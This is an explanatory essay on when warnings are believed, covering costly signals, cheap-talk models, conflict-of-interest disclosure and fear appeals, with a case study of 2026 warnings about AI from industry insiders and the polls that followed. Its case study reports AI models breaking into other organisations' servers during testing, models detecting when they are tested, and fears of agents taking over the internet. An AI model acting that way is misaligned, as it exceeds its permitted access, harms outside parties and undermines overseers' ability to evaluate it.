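People with a poor reputation can also be convincing if they argue for something that would hurt them. In 1966 the psychologists Walster, Aronson and Abrahams had students read statements by a criminal or a prosecutor about whether the courts should have more power. The criminal persuaded hardly anyone when arguing for weaker courts, but was about as persuasive as the prosecutor when arguing for stronger ones. Rozenberg Quarterly's textbook chapter *Being Human Chapter 8 Persuasion* uses the result to illustrate how people trust speakers who have nothing to gain.

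Eagly, Wood and Chaiken examined the reasoning behind this in a 1978 experiment, which Wood (1978) describes in *Generality of the causal inference mediation of opinion change*. Participants read about a company that was polluting a river near a small town, and then a speech by a lawyer running for mayor, who took the environmentalists' side. Some participants learned whether he had previously worked with environmental or industrial interests. Others learned whether his audience was made up of company workers or of environmentalists and people who lived off tourism.

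When the lawyer's speech matched his background, participants thought he was sincere but saw the issue one-sidedly, which the researchers call a knowledge bias. When it matched what his audience wanted to hear, participants thought he was insincere, which the researchers call a reporting bias. He was more persuasive when he contradicted participants' expectations, because then the facts seemed the most likely reason for his position.

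Listeners may doubt a messenger's judgment or honesty, and the two doubts call for different remedies. They may think that an epidemiologist who has spent a career on outbreaks sincerely sees them everywhere. Agreement from a specialist in another field might ease that doubt, but giving up a consulting fee would not. If they suspect that a mask manufacturer is exaggerating to sell masks, the financial interest is the problem. Motives can also be hard to read, since an AI company's leader who calls AI dangerous may be speaking against the company's interest or advertising how powerful its product is.

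Wood expected this effect to have a limit. If a speaker's position is very far from the listener's, the listener may reject it as biased even when it goes against the speaker's interest. Warnings about exponential threats are prone to this because the forecast sounds extreme while the present figures are small. A speaker's stake in the outcome does less harm among people who already agree, according to PsyPost's *Persuasive messages with ulterior motives are more effective*. So a stake hurts a warning most among people who still need convincing.

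### Why words alone can carry little information

Economists reach a similar conclusion without relying on psychology. In 1982 Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel analysed strategic information transmission, now usually called cheap talk, in which one person knows something that another does not and can say anything about it without penalty.

Suppose a threat's severity is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 100, and the listener wants to match the response to the severity. The speaker knows the severity but always wants a response 10 points stronger. If the listener took the speaker's figures literally, the speaker would add 10 to each. The listener expects this and subtracts 10, so the speaker adds more, and exact figures become meaningless.

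A speaker who wants a response 10 points stronger than the threat's severity can still credibly use rough categories, calling a threat "mild" if its severity is below 30 and "serious" if it is above. The listener responds to "mild" at 15, the middle of that range, and to "serious" at 65. At a severity of exactly 30, the speaker would like a response of 40, which is 25 points from either, so both words suit the speaker equally. Below 30 the speaker prefers "mild", and above it "serious". But "serious" covers everything from 30 to 100, so it conveys little. If the speaker wanted a response 25 points stronger instead of 10, even these rough categories would not be credible, and the listener would learn nothing.

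"Mild" is the more precise word in this example. When someone who usually wants a strong response says a threat is small, the statement deserves attention for much the same reason as the criminal's call for stronger courts.

A costly signal, an act that an insincere speaker would not find worthwhile, can restore the lost information. Suppose an insincere speaker would gain $1 million from being believed, while a sincere one values the resulting protection at $5 million. If the speaker has to give up $2 million to issue the warning, only the sincere one will do it.

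### How far a warning should raise belief

Suppose a listener thinks a threat has a 10 percent chance of being real, and then hears a warning. By Bayes' rule, how much the warning should change that estimate depends on how much more likely the warning would be if the threat were real than if it were not.

If 10 of 100 possible threats are real, a sincere but fallible speaker might warn of 9 of the real ones and, by mistake, 9 of the 90 unreal ones. Half of these warnings are correct, so hearing one should raise a listener's belief that the threat is real from 10 to 50 percent. If a self-interested speaker would warn in all 100 cases, a warning should leave that belief at 10 percent.

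| Who gives the warning | Chance of a warning if the threat is real | Chance of a warning if it is not | Belief after the warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| A speaker who would warn anyway | 100% | 100% | 10% |
| A speaker equally likely to be sincere or to warn anyway | 95% | 55% | 16% |
| The same speaker, after a costly signal that a sincere speaker would always give and one insincere speaker in ten would | 50% | 10% | 36% |
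| A speaker who is certainly sincere | 90% | 10% | 50% |

A listener who is certain that a speaker is sincere may still give the warning only a 50 percent chance of being right, because honest people make mistakes. A costly signal, such as resigning over a danger, is evidence that the speaker is trustworthy, but it isn't evidence of expertise. The speaker still needs to show that the warning is correct.

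Under the cost-loss rule, the messenger matters only when trust would change the decision. If a precaution is worth taking at a probability of 5 percent, the listener should take it whoever is speaking. If it is worth taking only at 60 percent or more, none of these warnings is enough. If the threshold is 30 percent, a warning is enough only when it comes with the costly signal. A speaker who cannot earn more trust may therefore do better to propose a cheaper first step, which is worth taking at a lower probability.

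### Cassandra's problem

In Greek myth, Apollo cursed the Trojan princess Cassandra to make true prophecies that nobody believed. *Cassandra's Curse* (Colo, 2021) uses a cheap-talk model from game theory to explain how true warnings could be disbelieved without a curse, taking climate change as the example.

1. An expert learns how damaging emissions are and announces it. The public cannot check the figure.
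2. Each person benefits from their own emissions and ignores the harm these do to others.
3. The expert cares about everyone. Whatever the true figure, the expert wants people to emit less than they would choose if they knew it.
4. If people believed the expert's figures, the expert would have a reason to exaggerate them.
5. People know this, so they ignore the announcement and act on what they believed before.

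Colo shows that this happens whenever the number of listeners is at least ½(1 + b/a), where a is the lowest possible severity and b the highest. If the worst case is nine times as severe as the mildest, five listeners are enough. If damage rises no faster than the square of emissions, two listeners are enough for any range of severity.

People in this model distrust the expert, even though the expert has no selfish motive, because they disagree with the expert about what to do. They would believe an expert who could accept whatever they chose to do with the truth. Colo calculates that society would then be better off, even though people would still emit too much. This is a reason to separate the body that publishes a forecast from the one that campaigns for a policy.

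The model leaves out much that helps real warnings. Colo acknowledges that it is an extreme case, in which people have only the expert's word. It also depends on a conflict between private and common interests. A family in a tornado's path and the forecaster both want the family to survive, so the forecaster has no reason to exaggerate. But early in an epidemic, a healthy young person may reasonably suspect that officials are overstating the personal risk to protect others, even when they are not.

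### What disclosure repairs

The usual remedy for a conflict of interest is to disclose it. In 2005 Cain, Loewenstein and Moore tested this remedy with a guessing game. Volunteers estimated the value of jars of coins that they saw only briefly and from a distance, each with help from an adviser who had examined the jar closely. Some advisers earned more when the guess was accurate, and others when it was high.

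Advisers who profited from high guesses gave inflated advice, and they inflated it further when the volunteers knew about this incentive. The average suggestion rose from about $20 to about $24. The volunteers discounted the advice, but not enough to offset the extra exaggeration, so they did worse with disclosure than without it. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore suggest that advisers exaggerate to make up for the discount they expect, and that they feel freer to mislead someone who has been warned.

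Many listeners fail to discount what a speaker says when they know the speaker has a conflict of interest, though in theory they should. The economists Coffman and Niehaus (2014) had sellers on commission talk to buyers about an iPad, a lottery and a delayed payment. The sellers persuaded the buyers to pay more, even though the buyers knew about the commission.

Disclosing a conflict of interest lets listeners seek a second opinion and protects the speaker from a damaging discovery later, but listeners still won't know how much to discount the warning. Someone who reads "the author holds shares in a vaccine company" is better off looking for a forecast from a person who holds none than guessing how much the author may have exaggerated.

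### Scientists' conduct and public trust

Listeners also check whether speakers follow their own advice. In a 2016 study, Attari, Krantz and Weber had Americans read about a climate researcher who recommended flying less and saving energy at home. Participants who read that the researcher had a large carbon footprint found the researcher much less credible and were less willing to cut their own energy use. This was true whether or not they considered climate change important.

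A researcher's flights have no bearing on how much carbon dioxide warms the planet, but listeners who cannot check the science can reasonably treat a speaker's conduct as some evidence of what the speaker believes. It is weak evidence, because one person's flights make almost no difference to the climate, and someone can sincerely want a law that would bind everyone without acting alone. A 2019 study by the same team found that a large carbon footprint also reduced support for the policies the speaker advocated, and that speakers who had since cut their emissions recovered much of their credibility. Both studies used written descriptions and stated intentions, so they show less about what people do.

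Scientists are already fairly well trusted. In a 2025 study of nearly 72,000 people in 68 countries, Cologna, Mede and colleagues found that average trust in scientists was 3.6 on a scale from 1 to 5, and no country's average was low. Of those surveyed, 78 percent considered scientists qualified, but only 57 percent thought most of them were honest, and 42 percent thought they paid attention to other people's views. Scientists therefore have more room to improve their perceived honesty and openness than their perceived competence, and listing more credentials will not help them do so.

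Admitting uncertainty does not seem to reduce trust in the messenger. Dries, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources*, combined 28 studies and found no overall effect on trust. In 23 of the studies, trust did not change significantly. A scientist can therefore give a doubling time as a range without expecting to lose the audience's trust.

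### A stake does not make a claim false

A vaccine company may be right that an epidemic is coming, and it would be a mistake to reject its warning because it sells vaccines. As the table shows, a warning from someone who would give it whether or not an epidemic was coming leaves the probability at 10 percent and is no reason to lower it.

A speaker's stake in the outcome is a reason to trust their testimony less, but it doesn't weaken evidence that listeners can check. If a company publishes hospital admissions that anyone can compare with the hospitals' own records, the growth rate is the same whoever calculates it. Listeners can also learn from statements a company did not intend for them. For example, oil companies' private forecasts of warming are better evidence than their public reassurances.

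Evidence from a speaker with a stake still needs care, because the speaker chooses what to publish. A company that releases figures only from the three cities with the fastest growth can mislead without publishing a false number. The listener needs all the data, or at least data selected by a rule the speaker fixed in advance.

People examine evidence more closely when the subject matters to them. Chaiken (1980) found that listeners who felt involved in a topic responded to the number of arguments, while the others responded to how likeable the speaker was. An exponential threat affects few people at first, so most of the early audience will probably judge the messenger instead of the evidence.

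### What a messenger with a stake can do

The simplest option is to let someone else give the warning. A company that detects a threat can take its data to a public agency or university and leave the announcement to them. If that isn't possible, the speaker can make the claim less dependent on trust in several ways.

Outside verification works if the verifier sees the raw data, can publish an unwelcome conclusion and does not depend on the speaker for income. Limits on access matter as much as the verifier's reputation. For example, readers of METR's assessment had to take part of the conclusion on trust because of Anthropic's redactions. Verification also takes time, so a company that expects to need it should arrange it before it has anything to announce.

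A joint statement with rivals helps only if the rivals have different interests. Two mask manufacturers would give the same warning whether or not it was true, so the second signature adds nothing. An airline's signature on a mask manufacturer's forecast is much stronger evidence, because airlines lose money when people fear an epidemic.

Speakers can also give up their financial stake in the warning. An investor who has bet on a crash can close the position before warning of one, and the fire investigator could have sold his stock before reporting. This makes a speaker more believable only if outsiders can see it and the speaker cannot quietly reverse it. Promising to donate any future profits is less convincing than giving up the stake.

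Publishing the data and the method lets other people repeat the calculation. If the threat is growing fast, the speaker can also publish a forecast that people can soon check against events. In the Swiss scenario, a steady rise would bring the total to about 2,500 after six days, while doubling every three days would bring it to about 3,900. The difference should be visible even in imperfect data, though in the second case the total would double twice during the wait. A speaker who publishes such forecasts from the first sign of growth can have a record for listeners to check by the time a costly decision is due.

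## Warnings about AI from people who build it

Staff at AI companies know more than almost anyone else about the newest models, and their incomes depend on what investors, customers and governments think of those models. Since 2023, many of them have warned that AI could cause a catastrophe. In September 2026, one of these warnings reached a far larger audience than the earlier ones had.

### From one sentence to seven posts

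In May 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on AI, left Google to speak freely about AI's dangers. He put the chance of a catastrophe at 10 to 20 percent. The same year the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 researchers and executives signed it, including Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, according to *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (Veiga, 2026).

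Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in May 2024, writing that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026, warning that "the world is in peril". In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of the leading AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist and co-founders of Anthropic, signed an open letter asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development.

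On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and explained why in seven posts on X. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. He wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", and that the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

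Coxon worried that a company under pressure to race will cut corners, just as models are becoming harder to monitor because they can detect when they are being tested. He did not accuse Anthropic of misconduct, and Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* reports that he had not seen it compromise safety to outlast its competitors.

Within hours, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment science, had replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone in the next decade at more than 10 percent. Two other Anthropic safety researchers, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, also backed Coxon's account.

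On 12 September, four days after the posts, Amodei said that the industry needed to slow down. He warned that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six months to a year unless companies spent more time on safeguards, and he set out a plan for companies and governments. Altman and Elon Musk endorsed the idea of cooperating on a slowdown, according to *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026). Amodei also said, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him," a remark that gave a personal blog post its title, *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026).

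The deadlines in these warnings are easy to confuse. The end of the decade is about four years away, but Coxon's own estimate was a 10 percent chance of extinction within ten years. If that risk were spread evenly, about four of the ten percentage points would fall before the end of 2030. Amodei's deadline was much closer, but it concerned control of the internet, not extinction.

### Why this warning spread

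Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to *‘Gambling with our lives’* (Huamani, 2026), though that figure probably counts views, including repeat views by the same person. By 13 September the count was 169 million, 28 times the figure for Leike's resignation post. Lichtenberg (2026) points out in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that more senior people had already said much the same thing. The argument itself therefore can't explain the difference.

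Three other explanations are that Coxon made a sacrifice by speaking, that AI agents had recently broken into other organisations' systems, and that the public had turned against the industry. The table shows how well they fit earlier warnings.

| Warning | Views | Did the speaker quit? | After the first break-ins? | After opinion turned against data centres? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leike, May 2024 | 6.1 million | Yes | No | No |
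| Sharma, February 2026 | About 1 million in two days | Yes | No | Just as it turned |
| Staff letter, July 2026 | No comparable figure | No | Yes | Yes |
| Coxon, September 2026 | Over 100 million in a day | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Anthropic's employees must stay six months before any of their shares vest, or become theirs to keep. Coxon left after four months and lost his. That makes his resignation a costly signal, and a stronger one than the departure of someone whose shares had already vested. But the lost equity cannot explain why his posts spread so widely on the first night. Axios reported it only after they had gone viral, so most early readers probably did not know about it. Leike and Sharma had also given up their jobs, with far less effect.

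The break-ins explain more. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Days later Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had got into three other organisations' systems during testing, and Meta reported a similar case in August. Some observers noted that people had switched off some of the guardrails in the OpenAI and Anthropic cases, but readers could still connect this news with Coxon's warning that AI systems would soon be able to "hack anything", whereas Sharma had no such example to point to in February.

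Public opinion had also changed. Hinton's warning came only months after the release of ChatGPT, when data centres were not yet a political issue. According to Lichtenberg, several organisations that track opinion found that most Americans turned against new data centres in February and March 2026. By September, 64 percent told Reuters/Ipsos that building them rapidly was not a good thing, and 77 percent were worried about electricity prices. People who already resented the industry had a reason to pass on an insider's criticism of it.

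Neither explanation easily accounts for the July letter. It followed the OpenAI break-in and the change in opinion, and it had more than 1,100 signatures, yet it did not attract comparable attention. This may be because nobody had quit, or because a request for tools to pace development is harder to repeat than "gambling with our lives". Perhaps a warning needed all of these things at once, but Coxon's is the only one in the table that had them all, so the comparison cannot show which mattered.

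Chance may have played a large part too. Lichtenberg describes what the scholars Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, in which a belief seems more and more plausible because people keep hearing it. A cascade can start because of something as trivial as which large accounts share a post first. It can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so the number of views should not change anyone's estimate of the danger.

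Agreement from well-informed colleagues is better evidence than view counts. The support of Hubinger, Marks and Benton makes it very unlikely that Coxon misrepresented what people at Anthropic think. It is weaker evidence that those people are right, because the three work for the same company and see much of the same information.

### Whether the warnings are marketing

Many sceptics suspect a commercial motive for the warnings. According to Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America*, the logic is that if AI is immensely powerful and dangerous, only a few companies can build it safely, and investors should want to own them. Anthropic raised $30 billion in February 2026 at a valuation of $380 billion, and by September it and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares to the public. Steve Dowling, a former technology executive, described the gloomy talk as a mixture of fundraising, self-justification,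 attention-seeking and perhaps ego.

The science writer Philip Ball makes a different criticism in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, one that would hold even if everyone were sincere. He argues that the industry has set the terms of the debate by promoting a myth of brilliant men whose inventions are beyond most people's understanding, and that it now seems to believe this myth. He complains that journalists hardly asked where Coxon's and Hubinger's claims came from, because they assumed the people who make the technology know best. The technology critic Paris Marx adds that the "science fictional storyline" of an AI apocalypse hypes the companies' products and plays down more ordinary harms.

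In August, three weeks before Coxon resigned, Amodei had defended his way of talking about risk in a post on X, which Ma (2026) summarised in *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust*. He said that people dislike AI because they distrust companies and governments in general, and that advertisements promising a cure for cancer would not help until AI had cured cancer. Until then, he would speak honestly about the risks, which he thought was no worse for public trust than ignoring them and might be better.

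This is a reasonable defence of candour but weak evidence of sincerity. If talking about danger does not reduce public trust in a company, a company that did not believe in the danger could do it just as easily.

A better reason to doubt the marketing theory is that the warnings seem to have put off much of the public. Gioino (2026), in *What Anthropic’s Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry’s painful lesson*, compares Anthropic with the airlines, which by the 1930s kept mountains, night flights and maintenance work out of their advertisements in case these reminded people of crashes. Gioino argues that Amodei's emphasis on safety impresses engineers, corporate customers and investors but suggests to everyone else that the whole industry is unsafe. In an NBC News poll only 26 percent of voters viewed AI positively, and several chief executives told Axios privately that they feared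 a movement to ban it. Warnings of catastrophe may therefore attract investors while alienating voters, and a company that needs the support of both cannot be sure that the warnings will help it.

Coxon's warning is the hardest to attribute to a commercial motive. He wrote that it was "not a marketing stunt", and he told Axios that he no longer had anything to gain from a higher valuation of Anthropic. But he still owns shares in OpenAI, so he would gain if fear of AI raised the whole industry's value and lose if it led to a ban. Ball's criticism also still applies to him despite his resignation, because he formed his views inside the industry.

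Researchers outside the companies partly agree. Hinton told the BBC's *Newsnight* on 9 September that Hubinger's estimate was "not unreasonable". Hinton left Google three years ago, so he has no employer to promote, though he comes from the same field. The International AI Safety Report for 2026, on which over 100 outside experts advised, is more cautious. According to Veiga, it found that current systems show early signs of some of the relevant abilities, but not enough to cause a loss of control. It called the risk's likelihood, nature and timing "unusually ambiguous". This supports taking the danger seriously, but not any particular percentage.

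Several kinds of evidence would help to show whether a company means what it says:

- **Private statements.** If executives and staff describe the risk to each other as they describe it to the public, they probably believe it. If they privately call the warnings useful publicity, they probably don't. As with the oil companies' forecasts, statements that nobody expected to become public are worth more than posts on X.
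- **Timing.** Warnings meant for investors should become louder before a company raises money. Ma notes that Amodei and Altman instead toned down their warnings about job losses as they prepared to sell shares. But Amodei called for a slowdown during the same period, so the pattern isn't clear.
- **Costs the company accepts.** Amodei says that Anthropic has supported policies that slow down the leading companies and give smaller rivals an advantage. Its lobbying on specific bills would be a better test than the statement, and giving up a profitable product would be better still.

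The conduct of individual researchers is harder to interpret. wennerberg (2026), in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, accepts that they are sincere but finds their behaviour strange. The safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, for example, wrote a long, careful post saying there was perhaps a 20 percent chance that AI would end normal life within a year, whether by death, enslavement or the damage from a wider disaster. wennerberg argues that most people who believed that would be frantic. The same reasoning applies to Hubinger, who thinks AI may kill everyone and works for a company that builds it.

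However, people may also stay because they believe AI is dangerous. Amodei has long argued that careful developers should build the most powerful AI before careless ones do, and someone who accepts this has a reason to work at Anthropic whatever the risk. Coxon worked on the same technology, shared the fear and left. Sincere people can stay or leave, so neither choice is strong evidence of what they believe.

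Proof that the people giving these warnings are sincere would not show that the danger is real. Events such as the July break-ins, which had victims outside the companies that built the models, are better evidence for judging the danger.

### What the polls found

Four polls published in the month after Coxon's resignation asked Americans about the danger, each in different words.

In a September survey, Politico asked more than 2,000 adults how likely it was that advanced AI could destroy humanity. About two-thirds chose a "moderate" chance or higher, including 17 percent who were "almost certain", while 22 percent thought the risk was very small or nonexistent. Harris voters were only somewhat more worried than Trump voters, at 70 percent to 60 percent. Just 26 percent of respondents thought AI leaders were issuing the warnings as a marketing stunt.

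CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (18 September 2026) reported that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, but wanted to slow development, not stop it.

On 30 September, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 38 percent of respondents were very concerned and 35 percent somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. 52 percent were more worried about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33 percent were more worried about AI agents acting on their own.

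Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) describes the AP-NORC poll of 8 October, in which 64 percent of respondents said that AI was developing too fast, 27 percent that the speed was about right and 8 percent that it was too slow. About three-quarters of Democrats and about half of Republicans said it was too fast. Around eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

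Small differences in wording produced large differences in the results. When asked whether AI "could destroy humanity," a question about possibility, two-thirds saw at least a moderate chance. When *The Argument*, an online magazine, asked 3,008 registered voters in May and June whether extinction was likely, 27 percent said that it was (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). Similarly, 48 percent of Politico's respondents agreed that AI was advanced enough to justify an outright pause. But when Quinnipiac offered four options, only 30 percent chose stopping until someone could evaluate the systems' safety, while 47 percent chose slowing down. Any single figure for support for a pause therefore depends partly on which alternatives the pollster offered.

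Quinnipiac also found that 74 percent had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Earlier, in May, CBS News (2026) found that 78 percent thought the companies were trying to give themselves more power. Yet most people did not dismiss the warnings as marketing. People can distrust a company and still believe it when it says something unflattering about its own product.

Telling whether September's warnings changed minds requires asking the same question before and after them. Only Quinnipiac's question on whether AI will do more harm than good in people's daily lives was asked in the same form both times. The March figure comes from Bloomberg Law's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). For the other two subjects in the table, the earlier polls asked similar questions. These were a December YouGov survey reported by Newcomer, the survey in Pew Research Center's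 *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), and a May poll described by YouGov (2026).

| Subject | Before September 2026 | After Coxon's posts | Same question? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will do more harm than good in daily life | 55% (Quinnipiac, March) | 53% (Quinnipiac, September) | Yes |
| Concern that AI threatens humanity | 77%, of whom 39 points "very" (YouGov, December) | 73%, of whom 38 points "very" (Quinnipiac, September) | No |
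| AI is developing too fast | 63% (Pew, February); 71% (YouGov, May) | 64% (AP-NORC, October) | No |

None of the three rows shows a rise. The clearest increase came earlier, when the share of people expecting more harm than good from AI rose by 11 points in Quinnipiac's poll between April 2025 and March 2026. Semafor reports that the share in Gallup's survey also rose, from 31 percent to nearly 40 percent in a year. The simplest reading is that Coxon reached an audience that was already worried.

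The table also doesn't show that his warning had no effect. Quinnipiac's repeated question is about daily life, and someone might come to fear extinction without expecting AI to affect their own daily life. The six months between its two polls also included the break-ins, disputes over data centres, an election campaign and several warnings from company leaders, which could have pushed opinion in different directions and cancelled out. Each poll also questioned a new sample, so a difference of two points may be due to chance. Measuring the effect of the posts would require either interviewing the same people before and after, or showing the posts to a randomly chosen half of a group and comparing their answers with the other half's.

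### Attention, belief and action

The September warnings attracted a great deal of attention, and the polls suggest that most people already believed AI posed some danger, but few considered it a top priority. In *The Argument*'s poll, only 6 percent of voters named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction but did not name it as one of their top two issues.

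Voters may rank issues by what they think politicians can fix, and so have little reason to prioritize a danger when they see no useful response to it. AP-NORC found that few Americans thought either party was better at handling AI, and Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver, told the Associated Press that he had no way to control where it was going.

Politicians reacted quickly. Within about two days, the Republican senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", and Bernie Sanders, an independent, said he would introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for an international treaty. These statements and proposals were far easier to make than a law that companies must obey.

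On 13 September, the day after Amodei called for a slowdown, President Trump played down the need for his administration to restrain AI development, though he accepted that some regulation was necessary. He opposed slowing down because China might gain an advantage. Two-thirds of the adults in AP-NORC's poll disapproved of his handling of AI.

Someone could accept everything Coxon wrote and still share Trump's objection that an American slowdown would only hand the lead to China. An agreement that binds both countries would answer that objection, and experts responding to the summer's break-ins called for more dialogue between them. China's leader, Xi Jinping, had warned in July that people must keep AI from evading human control. But when two governments make similar statements, neither can tell from them whether the other is complying.

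State governments acted more firmly, for a different reason. Over the summer of 2026 the governors of Texas, a Republican, and Pennsylvania, a Democrat, moved to pause or restrict data centres. Local opposition had already blocked or delayed at least 75 projects worth about $130 billion in the first three months of the year. This opposition began well before Coxon's posts, and higher electricity bills were a prominent concern. People see their bills every month and state officials already have powers over construction, but people get no such regular reminder of the risk of extinction, and officials have no established powers to deal with it.

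The companies also responded more readily to incidents than to warnings. After the July break-ins, OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some evaluations while they added monitoring and guardrails. This first step was easy and reversible, and it dealt with the tests in which the models had escaped. Slowing development is much harder, because a company that does it alone loses customers to its rivals. Amodei could therefore agree with most of what Coxon said and still propose a plan under which Anthropic would keep building. Paddo concludes that the two men disagreed only about how to respond to the facts, and more evidence of danger may not settle that. By the end of November, Anthropic had declared that it had met its own threshold for faster research. OpenAI's leaders had proposed shared limits on training, but these depended on an agreement among companies.

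By Amodei's own estimate, only six months to a year remained to act from 12 September 2026, so time would run out between March and September 2027. If a government needed a year to write, pass and enforce a law, the law would take effect just as time ran out at best, and six months too late at worst. In that case, only measures that the companies could take themselves, or emergency powers that a government already had, could work in time.

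## Wording a warning so that people prepare

By September 2026 most Americans were worried about AI, but few treated it as a priority. People often respond to warnings about other dangers in the same way, believing them but carrying on as before. Whether people prepare depends partly on how the warning is worded, which researchers have tested in many experiments. Some experiments measure what people believe, some what they say they support or intend to do, and a few what they actually do. A message that changes one of these often doesn't change the others.

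### Fear and what people do with it

A fear appeal is a message that tries to persuade people by frightening them. In 1953 Irving Janis and Seymour Feshbach gave American high-school students lectures on tooth decay, some much more alarming than others. The most alarming lecture changed the students' habits least. *Appeal to fear in health care* lists the defensive reactions that Janis and Feshbach described: people stopped paying attention, turned against the speaker, or played down the danger.

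In 1992, the communication researcher Kim Witte offered an explanation in four steps, the "extended parallel process model." *Fear Appeals*, a textbook chapter, describes it as the theory of fear-based messages that researchers use most today.

1. People judge how severe the threat is and how likely it is to affect them. If either seems low, they ignore the message.
2. If the threat seems serious, they become afraid and consider the recommended action. They ask themselves whether it would work and whether they could do it.
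3. If they think the answer to both is yes, they try to reduce the danger, for example by getting vaccinated.
4. If they think the answer to either is no, they are still afraid, so they try to reduce the fear instead. They avoid the subject, deny the threat or decide that the speaker is manipulating them.

The efficacy message, the part of a warning that deals with the second step, tells people what they can do and that it works.

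Under the model, more evidence of the danger would make an audience in denial more afraid without giving them a way to act, so denial would become more attractive. Someone who calls an epidemic forecast exaggerated may doubt the figures, or may not know how to keep an elderly parent safe. A better chart would help only if they doubt the figures.

### What the experiments on fear found

The largest test of these ideas is *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015), which combined 127 articles covering 248 separate samples and 27,372 people. Each experiment compared people who saw a frightening message with people who saw a milder one, a neutral one or none, and measured their attitudes, intentions or behaviour towards whatever the message recommended. Frightening messages raised these measures by 0.29 standard deviations on average, a fairly small effect. The average person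 who saw a frightening message was more persuaded than about 61 percent of those who did not.

| Type of message | Average effect, in standard deviations | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| With an efficacy message | 0.43 | 0.31 to 0.55 |
| Without an efficacy message | 0.21 | 0.13 to 0.29 |
| Recommending something people do once, such as a vaccination | 0.43 | 0.30 to 0.56 |
| Recommending something people must keep doing, such as exercise | 0.21 | 0.14 to 0.29 |
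| Stressing both that the harm is severe and that the reader is at risk | 0.39 | 0.28 to 0.50 |
| Stressing only that the harm is severe | 0.23 | 0.13 to 0.33 |

Frightening messages that said what to do were about twice as effective as those that didn't, as Witte's model predicts. The strong form of the model also predicts that frightening people without telling them what to do will backfire, but Tannenbaum and colleagues found no circumstances in which it backfired on average. Very frightening messages did about as well as moderately frightening ones, so beyond a moderate level, more fear seems to add nothing.

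The results for behaviour alone were less consistent. Messages that stressed only the severity of the harm changed attitudes and intentions, but their effect on behaviour was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Messages that also stressed the reader's own risk did change behaviour. This matters while a threat is still small, because people can easily agree that an epidemic would be terrible while assuming it will happen to someone else.

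An average can also hide failures. In an experiment on bulimia, a frightening message made people less likely to report seeking help when it came without an efficacy message, and much more likely when it came with one. Witte predicted this pattern, but each comparison involved only 22 people. *Misinformation lingers in memory* describes a study by Nyhan and colleagues in which pictures of sick children, meant to encourage vaccination, strengthened the false belief that vaccines cause autism.

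The finding that warnings don't backfire may not hold for a new threat, because most of the experiments concerned familiar risks such as smoking, dangerous driving and cancer. A smoker who sees a picture of a diseased lung already knows what to do, even if nobody tells them. Someone who reads about an unknown virus or an uncontrollable AI may not know, and is more likely to end up at Witte's fourth step.

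Researchers still disagree about whether frightening people works. *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* traces back decades a dispute in which some scholars argue that frightening messages work only in very rare cases. The most sceptical synthesis, from 2013, included only six studies. According to University of Waterloo's *Fear Appeals in Health Communication Campaigns*, it found that threat had a limited effect, and only when people felt able to act. Witte's synthesis with Mike Allen, *A meta-analysis of fear appeals* (2000), was more favourable, but also found that strong fear changed behaviour most when it came with a strong efficacy message. Both syntheses therefore suggest that a frightening warning should also show people that they can act.

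Bigsby and Albarracín (2022), in *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, found that frightening messages were more effective when they included information that the recommended action works. Telling people they could take that action made no measurable difference. If a warning has room for only one sentence of encouragement, "masks halve your risk" is probably better than "anyone can wear a mask".

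Much of this evidence doesn't measure whether people act. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a review of 54 articles, found that frightening messages generally improved people's attitudes and intentions. Only one of the studies measured whether people got vaccinated, and in that study the fear appeal made no difference. According to Medical Xpress (2015), Dolores Albarracín, who worked on both large syntheses, said that teaching people the skills they need would probably work better than fear in most contexts.

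### What people do between hearing and acting

Even people who find a warning convincing seldom act on it at once. Michael Lindell and Ronald Perry, American researchers who study how people respond to disasters, describe this interval in their "protective action decision model", which they last revised in 2012. People work through a series of questions:

- Is there a real threat that I need to pay attention to?
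- Do I need to protect myself?
- What could I do?
- Which of those options is best?
- Do I need to do it now?

When people can't answer one of these questions, they look for more information. They turn on the television, phone a relative, look out of the window or ask what the neighbours are doing. Sociologists call this "milling". It is sensible, because a warning may be mistaken or meant for somewhere else, but it takes time. People who hear only a siren can answer at most the first question, so they have to find out the rest for themselves.

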